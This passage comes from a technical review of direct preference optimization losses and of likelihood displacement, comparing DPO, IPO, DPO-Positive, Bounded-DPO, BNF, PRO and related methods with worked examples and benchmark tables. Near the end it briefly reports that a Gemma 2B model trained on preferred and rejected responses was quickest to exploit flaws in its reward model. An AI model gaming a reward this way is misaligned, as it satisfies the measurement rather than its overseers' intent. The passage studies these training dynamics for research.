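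The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by their score for a given model, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. For every model they tried, the higher a subset's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring subsets, it rose. Results on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, were similar.

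Unlike CHES, two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits that turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two final hidden representations. In almost all subsets selected by these measures, the chosen responses gained probability, and the few falls were small. Displacement therefore seems to come mainly from the pairs that CHES ranks highest.

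The score's success may be partly due to length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 percent of the inner products between hidden representations are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with a high score often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one, and length was not one of the two measures the score was compared with. To filter data, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that replaces the sums with averages.

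### Training to refuse that lowers refusals

The one-token experiments used artificial preferences. Razin and colleagues also tested a realistic task: training two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. They took the requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and had each model write two responses per request. A separate model labelled every response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties.

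The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70 percent of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. Refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. No part of this data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

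The likely explanation is the same as for "No" and "Never". If both responses refuse, the difference between them contains little about refusing, and lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers that of similar ones. But refusal rates also dropped, and the chosen responses lost probability, when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of compliant answers. Both answers in these pairs were harmful, so the probability they lost could have gone to refusals instead.

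When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of preference pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised the rates, but by less. The filter still worked when they kept up to 15 percent of the pairs, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models did not cause likelihood displacement either.

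The filter discards at least 85 percent of the data and mostly selects on a property that the labels already show. Pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply tend to have high scores, while pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have low ones. For this task, a developer could probably get much of the benefit by using the labels to drop pairs of the first kind. The score would be more useful where no such label exists, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering by it improves general chat training.

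### The squeezing effect

The similarity of the responses helps explain why the chosen one becomes less likely, but the rejected response's existing probability also matters. In the example, pushing down C, the most likely answer, raised the other three, while pushing down D, the least likely, has a different result.

| Steps of size 1 against D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
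| 1 | 0.190 | 0.315 | 0.464 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.278 | 0.591 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.771 | 0.0001 |

D could lose at most 0.1 in probability, but C gains 0.37 over the five steps, mostly from A and B, which the updates did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely response concentrates probability on the model's top choice.

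The gradient shows when it occurs. A small step against a response t raises the logit of any other response k by an amount proportional to pi(k). The average logit change, weighted by probability, is proportional to the sum of all squared probabilities minus pi(t). Response k gains probability only if its own logit change exceeds this average, so the condition is

pi(k) + pi(t) > sum over j of pi(j)^2.

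The sum of squares for the reference model is 0.3. When C is the target, pi(t) is 0.4 and every other response gains probability. When D is the target, a response gains only if its probability is above 0.2. B and C meet this condition, but A is at exactly 0.2 and loses probability if the step is larger than infinitesimal. As the distribution becomes more concentrated, the sum of squares grows and B also loses probability. If one response has a probability of 0.9 and the target is very rare, every response except the top one loses probability.

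Ren and Sutherland found this effect even in multiclass logistic regression, a simple classifier with a softmax output, according to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026). The effect therefore doesn't depend on a neural network or on language.

Each DPO update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. With one logit per complete response, the terms that cause squeezing cancel, but they do not cancel in a model that generates token by token. After the rejected response diverges from the chosen one, its remaining tokens are only pushed down. If another model wrote the response, many of these tokens may already be unlikely, and pushing them down squeezes probability into the top choice at each position. Shared parameters can then carry this change into the contexts of the chosen response, whose tokens also lose probability if they are not the model's top choices there.

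### Measurements on chosen, rejected and unrelated responses

Mouiche and Bahi measured how DPO changes the probability of responses outside the training pairs. They fine-tuned Pythia 410M, a small open model from 2023, on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. After preference training, the log-probability of chosen responses was 11.9 lower than under the SFT model. It fell by 26.4 for rejected responses and 27.6 for unrelated ones, but rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely outputs. Probability thus moved from the first three groups to outputs that were already likely, as the squeezing effect predicts.

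A fall of 11.9 in log probability makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. Spread over 100 tokens, that is only an 11 percent fall in probability per token, so modest changes in each prediction can produce a large change for the complete response.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely:

1. For each rejected response, compute s, the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current policy.
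2. Compute a gate g = sigma(50 · (s - 0.10)).
3. Multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by g, so that the loss becomes -log sigma(r_w - g · r_l).

Training treats the gate g as a constant when computing the gradient. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05, and it never falls below 0.007. A second version replaces the mean with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.005. With this gate, the push on the rejected response always keeps at least 0.44 of its strength.

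The gate also affects the chosen response indirectly. Once the rejected response has lost probability, r_l is negative, and the gate shrinks the margin by multiplying r_l by a number below 1. A smaller margin gives the pair more weight, so training pushes the chosen response's probability up for longer.

The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia 410M. IPO and Cal-DPO are DPO variants whose losses use fixed targets instead of rewarding an ever larger margin.

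| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | -11.9 | -26.4 | -27.6 |
| IPO | -1.0 | -9.4 | -7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | -6.7 | -3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +1.2 | -7.3 | -1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | -7.6 | -3.9 |

Both gates make the chosen responses slightly more probable instead of less, and prevent most of the loss on unrelated responses. Cal-DPO does the same without a gate, so limiting the margin may be enough. DPO-Shift scales the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, and its chosen responses still fell by 10.6. Weakening every rejection equally was not enough in this run, although another factor might have done better. A longer SFT stage, which Ren and Sutherland had proposed, did not help the chosen responses either, and they fell by 12.2.

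When the mean-based gate is nearly closed, the loss is close to -log sigma(r_w), which depends only on the chosen response. Its gradient points in the same direction as SFT's and weakens as the chosen response gains probability. Gate-DPO therefore becomes more like SFT on the chosen responses when the rejected ones become unlikely. Comparing it with SFT on the same chosen responses would show how much the rejected responses still contribute.

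The displacement varied greatly between models. On the same dialogues, DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.2 for Qwen1.5 7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA 7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that model size alone does not determine squeezing. However, LLaMA 7B's rejected responses fell by only 0.9, so DPO had hardly separated the pairs. The model's chosen responses may have been stable because training changed it so little. With Gate-DPO, the chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

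It is less clear that the answers improved. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared outputs on 30 prompts from models trained with and without gating, and the gated models won 52 to 69 percent of the time in each of the 32 comparisons. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the comparisons reuse the same few prompts and models, and Mouiche and Bahi ran no standard benchmark of answer quality. The trained models also had at most 7 billion parameters and were old by 2026.

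### Do responses outside the data keep their probability?

These measurements conflict with Theorem 4.1 of Pan and colleagues, by which a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the preference data. They conclude that DPO cannot promote a good response that the data do not cover.

The proof treats the log-ratio log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)) of each response as a free parameter and updates it separately. The loss does not contain the log-ratio of a response that appears in no pair, so its derivative is zero and the log-ratio stays the same. But the proof doesn't rescale the results so that the probabilities sum to one. In the paired update from the four-answer example, A, B, C and D would get values of 0.330, 0.300, 0.243 and 0.100, which sum to 0.972. Rescaling raises D from 0.100 to 0.103, although it appears in no pair.

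The theorem is therefore not exact even when every response has its own logit. In that case, the probability ratio between two responses absent from the data stays constant. For example, when the data contain only A and C, the ratio of B to D stays at three to one. For small steps, D's probability changes little, so the theorem is a reasonable approximation.

Because parameters are shared, training on a preference pair can substantially change the probability of responses outside that pair. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability, even though it appeared in no pair. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs, unrelated responses lost even more log-probability than the rejected ones.

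For responses that do appear in the data, Pan and colleagues add the proposition that a response gains probability if it wins more often than the current policy's implicit reward predicts, and loses probability if it wins less often. In the one-token experiments, the chosen token won every time and the model always predicted a win probability below 1, so the proposition implies that the token should have risen throughout. It fell by at least 0.21 in every run. The proposition assumes the same separate updates as the theorem.

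The practical advice about coverage holds only in a weaker form. Responses absent from the preference data gain or lose probability, but nothing in DPO's objective favours the good ones.

### When displacement is harmless

A model rarely needs to reproduce a particular chosen response, because many others may be just as good. If those gain the probability that the chosen response loses, the model's answers are no worse. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of the harm. In the one-token experiments, the largest fall was in Llama 3 8B, where probability moved from "Yes" to other spellings of "yes" and the answer did not change. Gemma 2B's fall of 0.21 was among the smallest, but part of that probability went to the opposite answer.

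Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and related methods have often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. A fall in the chosen response's probability could even be desirable if both responses in the pair are poor and a better answer becomes more likely. But the drop in refusals after training on pairs of compliant answers shows that probability does not always shift to better answers.

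The risk is greatest when a prompt has only a few kinds of answer and both responses in the pair are of the same kind. For open-ended prompts, Razin and colleagues' theory relates each response's gain in probability to its hidden representations, but it does not predict in general whether the responses that gain will be good or bad. Losses such as DPO-Positive directly discourage a fall in the chosen response's probability, which can also prevent a harmless shift to equally good wording. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, developers have to sample answers from the trained model and judge them. In the refusal experiment, the DPO loss fell as intended, and developers could tell only from the answers that the model had become less safe.

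## Changes to the loss that restrain the negative term

DPO's loss allows likelihood displacement. When a pair always has the same label, the loss also keeps pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero. Many later losses try to fix one or both problems.

The four-answer example shows what each change does to the optimum. Suppose each pair combines an independent draw from the chosen pool with one from the rejected pool. Among pairs that contain both A and C, A is then the chosen answer 30 times as often as C, because 0.5 · 0.6 is 30 times 0.1 · 0.1. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce such odds for every pair of answers, which happens when the probability of every answer in the data is proportional to

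pi_ref(y) · (pi_w(y)/pi_l(y))^(1/beta).

With beta = 1, this ratio optimum gives A, B and C probabilities in the proportions 15:6:1. D appears in neither pool, so the loss does not determine its probability. If D's probability were zero, those of A, B and C would be about 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05. The optima below also use beta = 1 unless stated otherwise, because at the more usual 0.1 almost all the probability not assigned to D would go to A.

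### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest change adds the SFT loss on the chosen response. The result, DPO+NLL (for negative log-likelihood), is

(DPO loss) - alpha · log pi(y_w|x).

Raising the probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor leaves the DPO term unchanged but lowers the SFT term, so the optimum gives D zero probability. The SFT term also pulls the probabilities of A, B and C towards their shares of the chosen pool, which are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The optimum is about (0.62, 0.32, 0.06, 0) at alpha = 0.1 and about (0.53, 0.39, 0.08, 0) at alpha = 1.

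Adding an SFT term with weight alpha to the DPO loss increases the push on the chosen response by alpha. The formula for the push on the rejected response stays the same, at beta · sigma(r_l - r_w). With the common settings beta = 0.1 and alpha = 1, training starts with a push of 1.05 on the chosen response and 0.05 on the rejected one. As the margin grows, the DPO part fades and the SFT part remains. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that an alpha large enough to prevent displacement therefore lets the SFT term dominate and moves the policy far from the reference model.

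In one experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 passes over 1 percent of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both chosen and rejected responses lost probability. DPO+NLL drove the probability of chosen responses towards 1 and that of rejected responses towards 0, and the policy moved far from the reference model. Training for so many passes on so little data exaggerates any tendency to memorize, but it makes the direction of training easy to see.

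*As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models trained with several losses, including CPO, which adds an SFT term and drops the reference model. CPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 33.9 to 44.6 percent, while DPO raised it to 60.4 percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model scored 78.5 percent before preference training, 79.2 percent after CPO and 70.5 percent after DPO. The SFT term may explain both CPO's smaller gain in chat and its preserved maths performance, but the missing reference model is another possible cause.

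### Penalizing only a fall in the chosen response

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

-log sigma(r_w - r_l - lambda · max(0, -r_w)).

When r_w is zero or positive, this is the DPO loss. When it is negative, the expression inside sigma becomes (1 + lambda) · r_w - r_l, so the upward push on the chosen response is 1 + lambda times the downward push on the rejected one. For the earlier pair, whose chosen and rejected log-probabilities had fallen by 2 and 5, with beta = 0.1, a lambda of 50 raises the loss from 0.554 to 9.7.

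DPO-Positive's penalty does not weaken the push on the rejected response. When the chosen response's probability has fallen, the penalty strengthens that push, because it shrinks the margin and so gives the pair more weight. If a pair always has the same label, training still drives the rejected response's probability towards zero, while the chosen response can stay where it started. In a small experiment with four prompts and four responses each, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive left one chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability, while responses outside the data still gained probability.

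A strong penalty can also keep bad answers from losing probability. At lambda = 50, the optimum in the four-answer example is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0). C makes up a tenth of the chosen pool, which is enough for the penalty to keep it at its reference probability of 0.4, so A gains only what D loses. Real datasets seldom contain the same response as both chosen and rejected, so this conflict should be rarer there.

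In the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) describe choosing DPO-Positive for the preference training of their Polish-language model after experiments with DPO, PPO, ORPO, SimPO and KTO (a loss for unpaired feedback). They trained on about 72,000 examples with beta = 0.05 and lambda = 2.5. Their formula doesn't multiply the penalty by beta, so this lambda corresponds to 50 in the formula above.

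They said they chose the loss because of the risk of likelihood displacement, especially when the two responses are similar. They also discarded pairs whose quality scores were less than two points apart on a ten-point scale, which probably removed some of the pairs most prone to this problem. Their choice shows that the loss works in a full training pipeline, but not how much the penalty contributed.

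### Weakening the rejected term

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

-log sigma(r_w - f · r_l).

The downward push on the rejected response is then f times the upward push on the chosen one. Raising A, B and C together now lowers the loss because r_w rises more than f · r_l does, so D again ends at zero. With f = 0.95, the optimum is about (0.66, 0.29, 0.05, 0), close to DPO's proportions. When labels are one-sided, the rejected response's probability still goes to zero.

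*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f, and shows that weakening the rejection by setting f below 1 involves a trade-off. After one step from the same starting point, DPO-Shift and DPO differ in the chosen response's log-probability by an amount proportional to 1 - f and to the inner product of the two responses' gradients. When the gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71 percent of UltraFeedback test pairs on Llama 3 8B, a weaker rejection leaves the chosen response more likely than DPO does. However, it also reduced the margin between the chosen and rejected responses for 82 percent of pairs. With f set to 1.05, which strengthens the rejection, the model soon produced unreadable text.

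At f = 0.95, perplexity on unseen chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, so each token was about four times as likely on average. By contrast, DPO-Shift barely reduced displacement in Mouiche and Bahi's runs. The same setting of f = 0.95 scored no higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a chat test, for either model. Yang and colleagues tried 16 fixed or gradually changing values of f. Seven beat DPO's score of 6.5 on Llama 3 8B, by at most 0.23 points, and three beat its score of 6.9 on Qwen 2 7B, by at most 0.17. Mao and colleagues point out that MT-Bench has only 80 questions and separates methods poorly, so the best of 16 settings could be ahead by chance.

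Cho and colleagues' own proposal, Bounded-DPO, weakens the rejection as the response becomes rare. It replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. In terms of the implicit reward, the loss is

-log sigma(r_w - beta · log(lambda · pi(y_l|x)/pi_ref(y_l|x) + 1 - lambda)).

The logarithm cannot fall below log(1 - lambda). At lambda = 0.5 and beta = 0.1, lowering the rejected response's probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the margin, so any further increase must come from the chosen response. For a given weight on the pair, the push on the rejected response starts half as strong as the push on the chosen one. It is only 9 percent as strong when the rejected response is a tenth as likely as under the reference model. Gate-DPO has a similar purpose, but it weakens the push based on the response's current probability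 per token, while this method uses how far the response's probability has fallen from its reference value.

For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the optimum gives the chosen response probability 1 and the rejected one 0, even though the push against the rejected response is bounded. They also prove that the chosen response never falls below (1 - lambda) times its reference probability, provided every step lowers the loss. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. In the four-answer example at lambda = 0.5, the optimum is about (0.47, 0.40, 0.13, 0), which leaves C with slightly more than its SFT share of 0.10.

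Cho and colleagues tested the four losses on instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (GSM8K). All scores are percentages from Qwen 2.5 models.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in all three columns, but by small margins and with one training run per setting. On the 0.5B model, under the looser scoring rule, it answered 121 of 541 prompts correctly, while DPO answered 110. DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive each scored below DPO in one column.

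### Aiming for a finite margin

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) stops the margin from growing forever. Write h for the difference between log(pi/pi_ref) for the chosen response and for the rejected one. The IPO loss is

(h - 1/(2 · beta))^2.

At beta = 0.1 the target for h is 5. If labellers always prefer A to C, IPO's loss reaches its minimum when the ratio of A's probability to C's is exp(5), or about 148, times what it was under the reference model. C then keeps a positive probability, whereas DPO would continue to lower it. The downward push on the rejected response's log-probability is 2 · (1/(2 · beta) - h), which is 10 at the start, 5 halfway to the target and zero at the target. Past the target, the push changes sign and raises the rejected response's log-probability.

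With mixed labels, the target cannot hold for every pair, so the optimum is a compromise. In the four-answer example at beta = 0.1, A, B and C share the probability not assigned to D in proportions of about 0.82, 0.17 and 0.01, while DPO would give almost all of it to A. Because the loss still depends only on a difference, it doesn't determine D's probability or prevent the chosen and rejected responses from both becoming less likely.

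In practice, smaller margins seem to limit that fall, which was slight with IPO in Mouiche and Bahi's runs. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, IPO scored 50.1 percent on Arena-Hard, about ten points below DPO, and 79.9 percent on GSM8K, about nine points above DPO. On Mistral 7B, IPO scored lower than DPO on both tests.

### Slowing down in both directions

Mao and colleagues argue that comparing the two responses is a poor way to control the negative gradient, particularly in mathematics. A correct and an incorrect solution may differ in one token, where the model gives the correct token a probability of, say, 0.8 and the incorrect one 0.05. If the reference model gives both tokens equal probability, the DPO margin at beta = 0.1 is 0.28, and the pair's gradient weight is still 43 percent of its maximum. DPO therefore continues to lower the wrong solution's probability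 long after the model has learned to avoid the error.

Their Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss controls each token separately. It has the form of an SFT loss, with a positive sign for preferred responses and a negative one for rejected responses, but its target distribution changes during training. If p is the policy's probability of the response's token and q is the reference model's, the target gives that token min(p/q, 1) and divides the rest among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The size of the push on the token's logit, before division by the response's length, is

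- p · (1 - q)/q if p is below q,
- 1 - p if p is at least q.

The push is largest when p = q. For a token with q = 0.5, it is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 when p has fallen to 0.25, and 0.05 when p has fallen to 0.05. It also shrinks if p rises, to 0.1 at p = 0.9. When p is below q, this is nearly the weighting that Le Roux and colleagues use for wrong answers, but applied to each token and with the reference model in place of the older policy. Tokens that occur in the same context in both responses receive opposite pushes, which cancel if the responses have equal length.

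The slowdown also weakens corrections, both the push down on a rejected token that has become more likely and the push up on a chosen token that has become less likely. BNF slows the shift in probability but never stops it, so its protection depends on training ending in time. In the four-answer example, following the average update indefinitely moves all probability to A.

Mao and colleagues tested it on three models. The table gives percentages, with Arena-Hard corrected for length.

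| Training | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B: Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 | 54.9 | 87.9 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 | 77.3 | 88.5 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 72.6 | 87.7 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 77.5 | 88.0 |

BNF lost less mathematical ability than SimPO on Llama and Mistral while doing about as well or better in chat. Its advantage over DPO is less consistent. On Llama it preserved more mathematical ability but gained less in chat, on Mistral the reverse happened, and on Gemma the two were nearly equal. BNF also has no beta or margin to tune.

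### Anchoring the pair to everything else

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace displacement to a missing part of the loss. Their starting point is an exact split of the DPO loss, which is easiest to see for one pair. With d = r_w - r_l,

-log sigma(d) = -d/2 + (-(1/2) · log sigma(d) - (1/2) · log sigma(-d)).

The first part, the optimizer, pushes the margin d up with constant force. Averaged over all pairs, it becomes a sum over single responses, each weighted by its win rate minus one half. The second part, the regularizer, doesn't use the preference labels. It is lowest at d = 0 and pulls the margin back toward zero with a force of sigma(d) - 1/2.

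If DPO's regularizer covered every pair of possible responses, it would be lowest only when the policy equals the reference model. But DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where it depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The probabilities of both responses can therefore drift up or down together, which Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination. Since the regularizer needs no labels, they propose extending it to unlabelled responses.

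Listing all those responses is impossible, so their method, PRO, treats them as one "hyper response" H. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no compute to calculate. For preference pairs, PRO in effect adds comparisons between each labelled response and H, and counts those comparisons as ties.

Suppose the data contain a single pair, with A chosen over C, so H consists of B and D. If the labelled responses receive half the weight in the regularizer, the optimum gives A 0.35, C 0.24, and B and D together 0.41. The regularizer holds A and C near their reference probabilities, so C's probability does not go to zero even though C is always the rejected response. PRO does not determine how B and D divide their share. Guo and colleagues accept this because the total for H is fixed and most unlabelled responses start with tiny probabilities.

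For a real language model, H contains nearly all the probability under both the policy and the reference model, so its implicit reward is close to zero. The ties therefore directly penalize any labelled response whose probability moves far from its reference value, up or down. In the one-pair example, the implicit reward settles at about 0.53 for the chosen response and -0.53 for the rejected one. At beta = 0.1, these correspond to log-probability changes of about 5.3 and -5.3. The loss stops pushing the rejected response down at that point, and pushes it back up if it falls further.

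Guo and colleagues aligned Pythia 6.9B with Anthropic's dialogue dataset at beta = 0.1. During DPO training, responses became much longer and the win rate fell sharply, while both stayed stable with PRO. On Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, PRO scored 20.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction and DPO scored 18.4. The largest difference was on IFEval, where PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. On three other benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.6 points. The Mistral scores are each method's best over several values of beta. The Pythia comparison used a fixed beta, so part of PRO's stability there may come from a value that suits PRO better than DPO.

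### Losses without a reference model

SimPO removes the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens, its loss is

-log sigma((beta/|y_w|) · log pi(y_w|x) - (beta/|y_l|) · log pi(y_l|x) - gamma),

where gamma is a margin by which the chosen response should win. Dividing by length keeps a long response from scoring low merely because it has more tokens. The pair's weight now depends on which response the policy finds more likely per token, not on how far either has moved since training began. Nothing in the loss ties the policy to its starting point, and one-sided labels still push the rejected response towards zero. The fall from 78.5 to 56.6 percent on GSM8K in Mao and colleagues' Llama comparison shows how costly this can be, although the loss on Gemma was only 0.2 points.

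ORPO uses an SFT term in place of the reference model and was designed to start directly from a pretrained model. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. ORPO scores a response by its log-odds, log(p/(1 - p)), and minimizes

-log p(y_w) - lambda · log sigma(log-odds of y_w - log-odds of y_l).

The push on the rejected response is proportional to sigma(log-odds of y_l - log-odds of y_w)/(1 - p(y_l)), so it weakens as the log-odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. The SFT term keeps training the model toward the chosen responses, and so toward the pool they come from, however large the gap is.

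### Comparing the losses under equal conditions

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own proposals. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026; first posted in 2025) instead compared eight losses using the same SFT model, data and tuning budget in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each loss, and added a beta to losses that lacked one. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, following general instructions from UltraFeedback and solving math problems, with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

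The losses differ in the score they use, which is either the ratio to a reference model or the log-odds, and in whether they compare two responses or treat each alone. Pairwise losses depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, while pointwise losses separately push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The table gives percentage win rates for Llama 3.2 3B on summaries and Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard.

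| Loss | Type | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, and the same happened with Mistral 7B. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this clean would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring. Among the pairwise losses, the intervals (roughly ±2 points) overlap, and neither the reference ratio nor the log-odds was consistently better. The two types hardly differed on the easy summarization task, and results were mixed with the 3B model on UltraFeedback.

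Without its SFT term and with beta = 1, ASFT is the original unlikelihood loss, -log p(y_w) - log(1 - p(y_l)), applied to whole responses by taking p as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The DPO paper did not compare DPO with this loss. The bounded penalty did not destroy the model, but ASFT came last on both tests even with beta tuned.

In an earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO applied after a separate SFT stage had a win rate of 24.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2 without its SFT term and 13.4 percent with it. An SFT term may therefore protect the chosen responses' probability but considerably reduce chat quality, as CPO's results also suggest.

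Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, while such shifts don't affect pairwise losses. Guo and colleagues call this insensitivity underdetermination and consider it a defect. The comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because PRO keeps the pairwise comparisons and adds an anchor. It does count against treating the chosen responses' probability as a measure of quality, since Cal-DPO raised that probability in Mouiche and Bahi's runs but scored almost four points below DPO in this comparison.

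DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift, Bounded-DPO, BNF and PRO were not among the eight losses, so their claimed gains remain untested under these conditions. Many of those gains are one or two points. Tuning beta alone raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. If the DPO baseline did not receive the same hyperparameter search as a new loss, a two-point lead over it may therefore come from better tuning.

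## Training on unpaired or only negative examples

Preference pairs are not always available. A user may flag an answer as wrong without writing a better one, and a program that checks solutions to maths problems marks each one separately. If the loss contains only a bad response, there is no chosen response to indicate which responses should gain probability. That information has to come from the reference model, a second dataset, the model's own output or the probabilities the model already assigns.

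### The reference model as the positive example

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive an objective for training on failures alone. A response y either succeeds, with probability p(S|y), or fails, with probability p(F|y). The policy should maximize the probability of success. Let f be the share of the reference model's responses that fail.

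Their derivation uses expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between two steps. The first finds the distribution of the reference model's successful responses, which by Bayes' rule is

q(y) = pi_ref(y) · p(S|y) / (1 - f).

The second fits the policy to q by maximizing the sum over y of q(y) · log pi(y). If every label is either success or failure, this is SFT on only the reference model's successes.

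The failures enter through the identity p(S|y) = 1 - p(F|y). Substituting it into q and multiplying by 1 - f turns the objective into

(sum over y of pi_ref(y) · log pi(y)) - (sum over y of pi_ref(y) · p(F|y) · log pi(y)).

The first sum equals -KL(pi_ref || pi) plus a constant. The second is f times the average of log pi over failed responses. After division by f, the policy should maximize

-(average of log pi over failures) - (1/f) · KL(pi_ref || pi).

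The KL term and its direction thus follow from the algebra. The direction is the reverse of the one in the usual regularized objective. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/f with a single tunable KL weight.

Suppose C is the only failure among the four answers. The reference model gives C a probability of 0.4, so the exact KL weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

| KL weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
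| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | no maximum | | | |

At a KL weight of 2.5, the optimum is the reference model with C removed and the other probabilities scaled up. A larger weight removes only part of C, and a smaller one makes the objective unbounded. This objective is the log-difference loss with the reference model as the chosen pool and alpha equal to one divided by the KL weight. The loss's assumption about bad responses in the chosen pool is correct here, because a fraction f of the reference model's responses are failures.

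Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested KL weights from 0 to 2 in simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run. The policy proposed four actions at a time, and a learned value function marked the best two as accepted and the other two as rejected. With rejected actions alone, learning needed a weight above 1, and without the KL term the policy could quickly collapse. This is consistent with the algebra, since the objective for rejections has no maximum at a weight of 1 or below whenever failures are distributed differently from the reference model's output. The weight made little difference with accepted actions alone. Their default for rejections was 2, which is 1/f when half the samples fail.

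The same pattern held for the language model Gemma 2B, trained on four responses per prompt ranked by a reward model. Training on rejected responses alone raised the reward if the KL weight was high enough, but training on both preferred and rejected responses raised it faster. The model trained on both was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, fell partway through training.

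A robot-stacking experiment shows how much negative examples can add to a mediocre anchor. A policy trained to imitate all 140,000 recorded episodes earned an average reward of 24, because many episodes were bad. One trained on only the accepted steps from the first 40,000 episodes earned 27. Imitating all the episodes while lowering the probability of the rejected steps raised the reward to 77, and also training on the accepted steps raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

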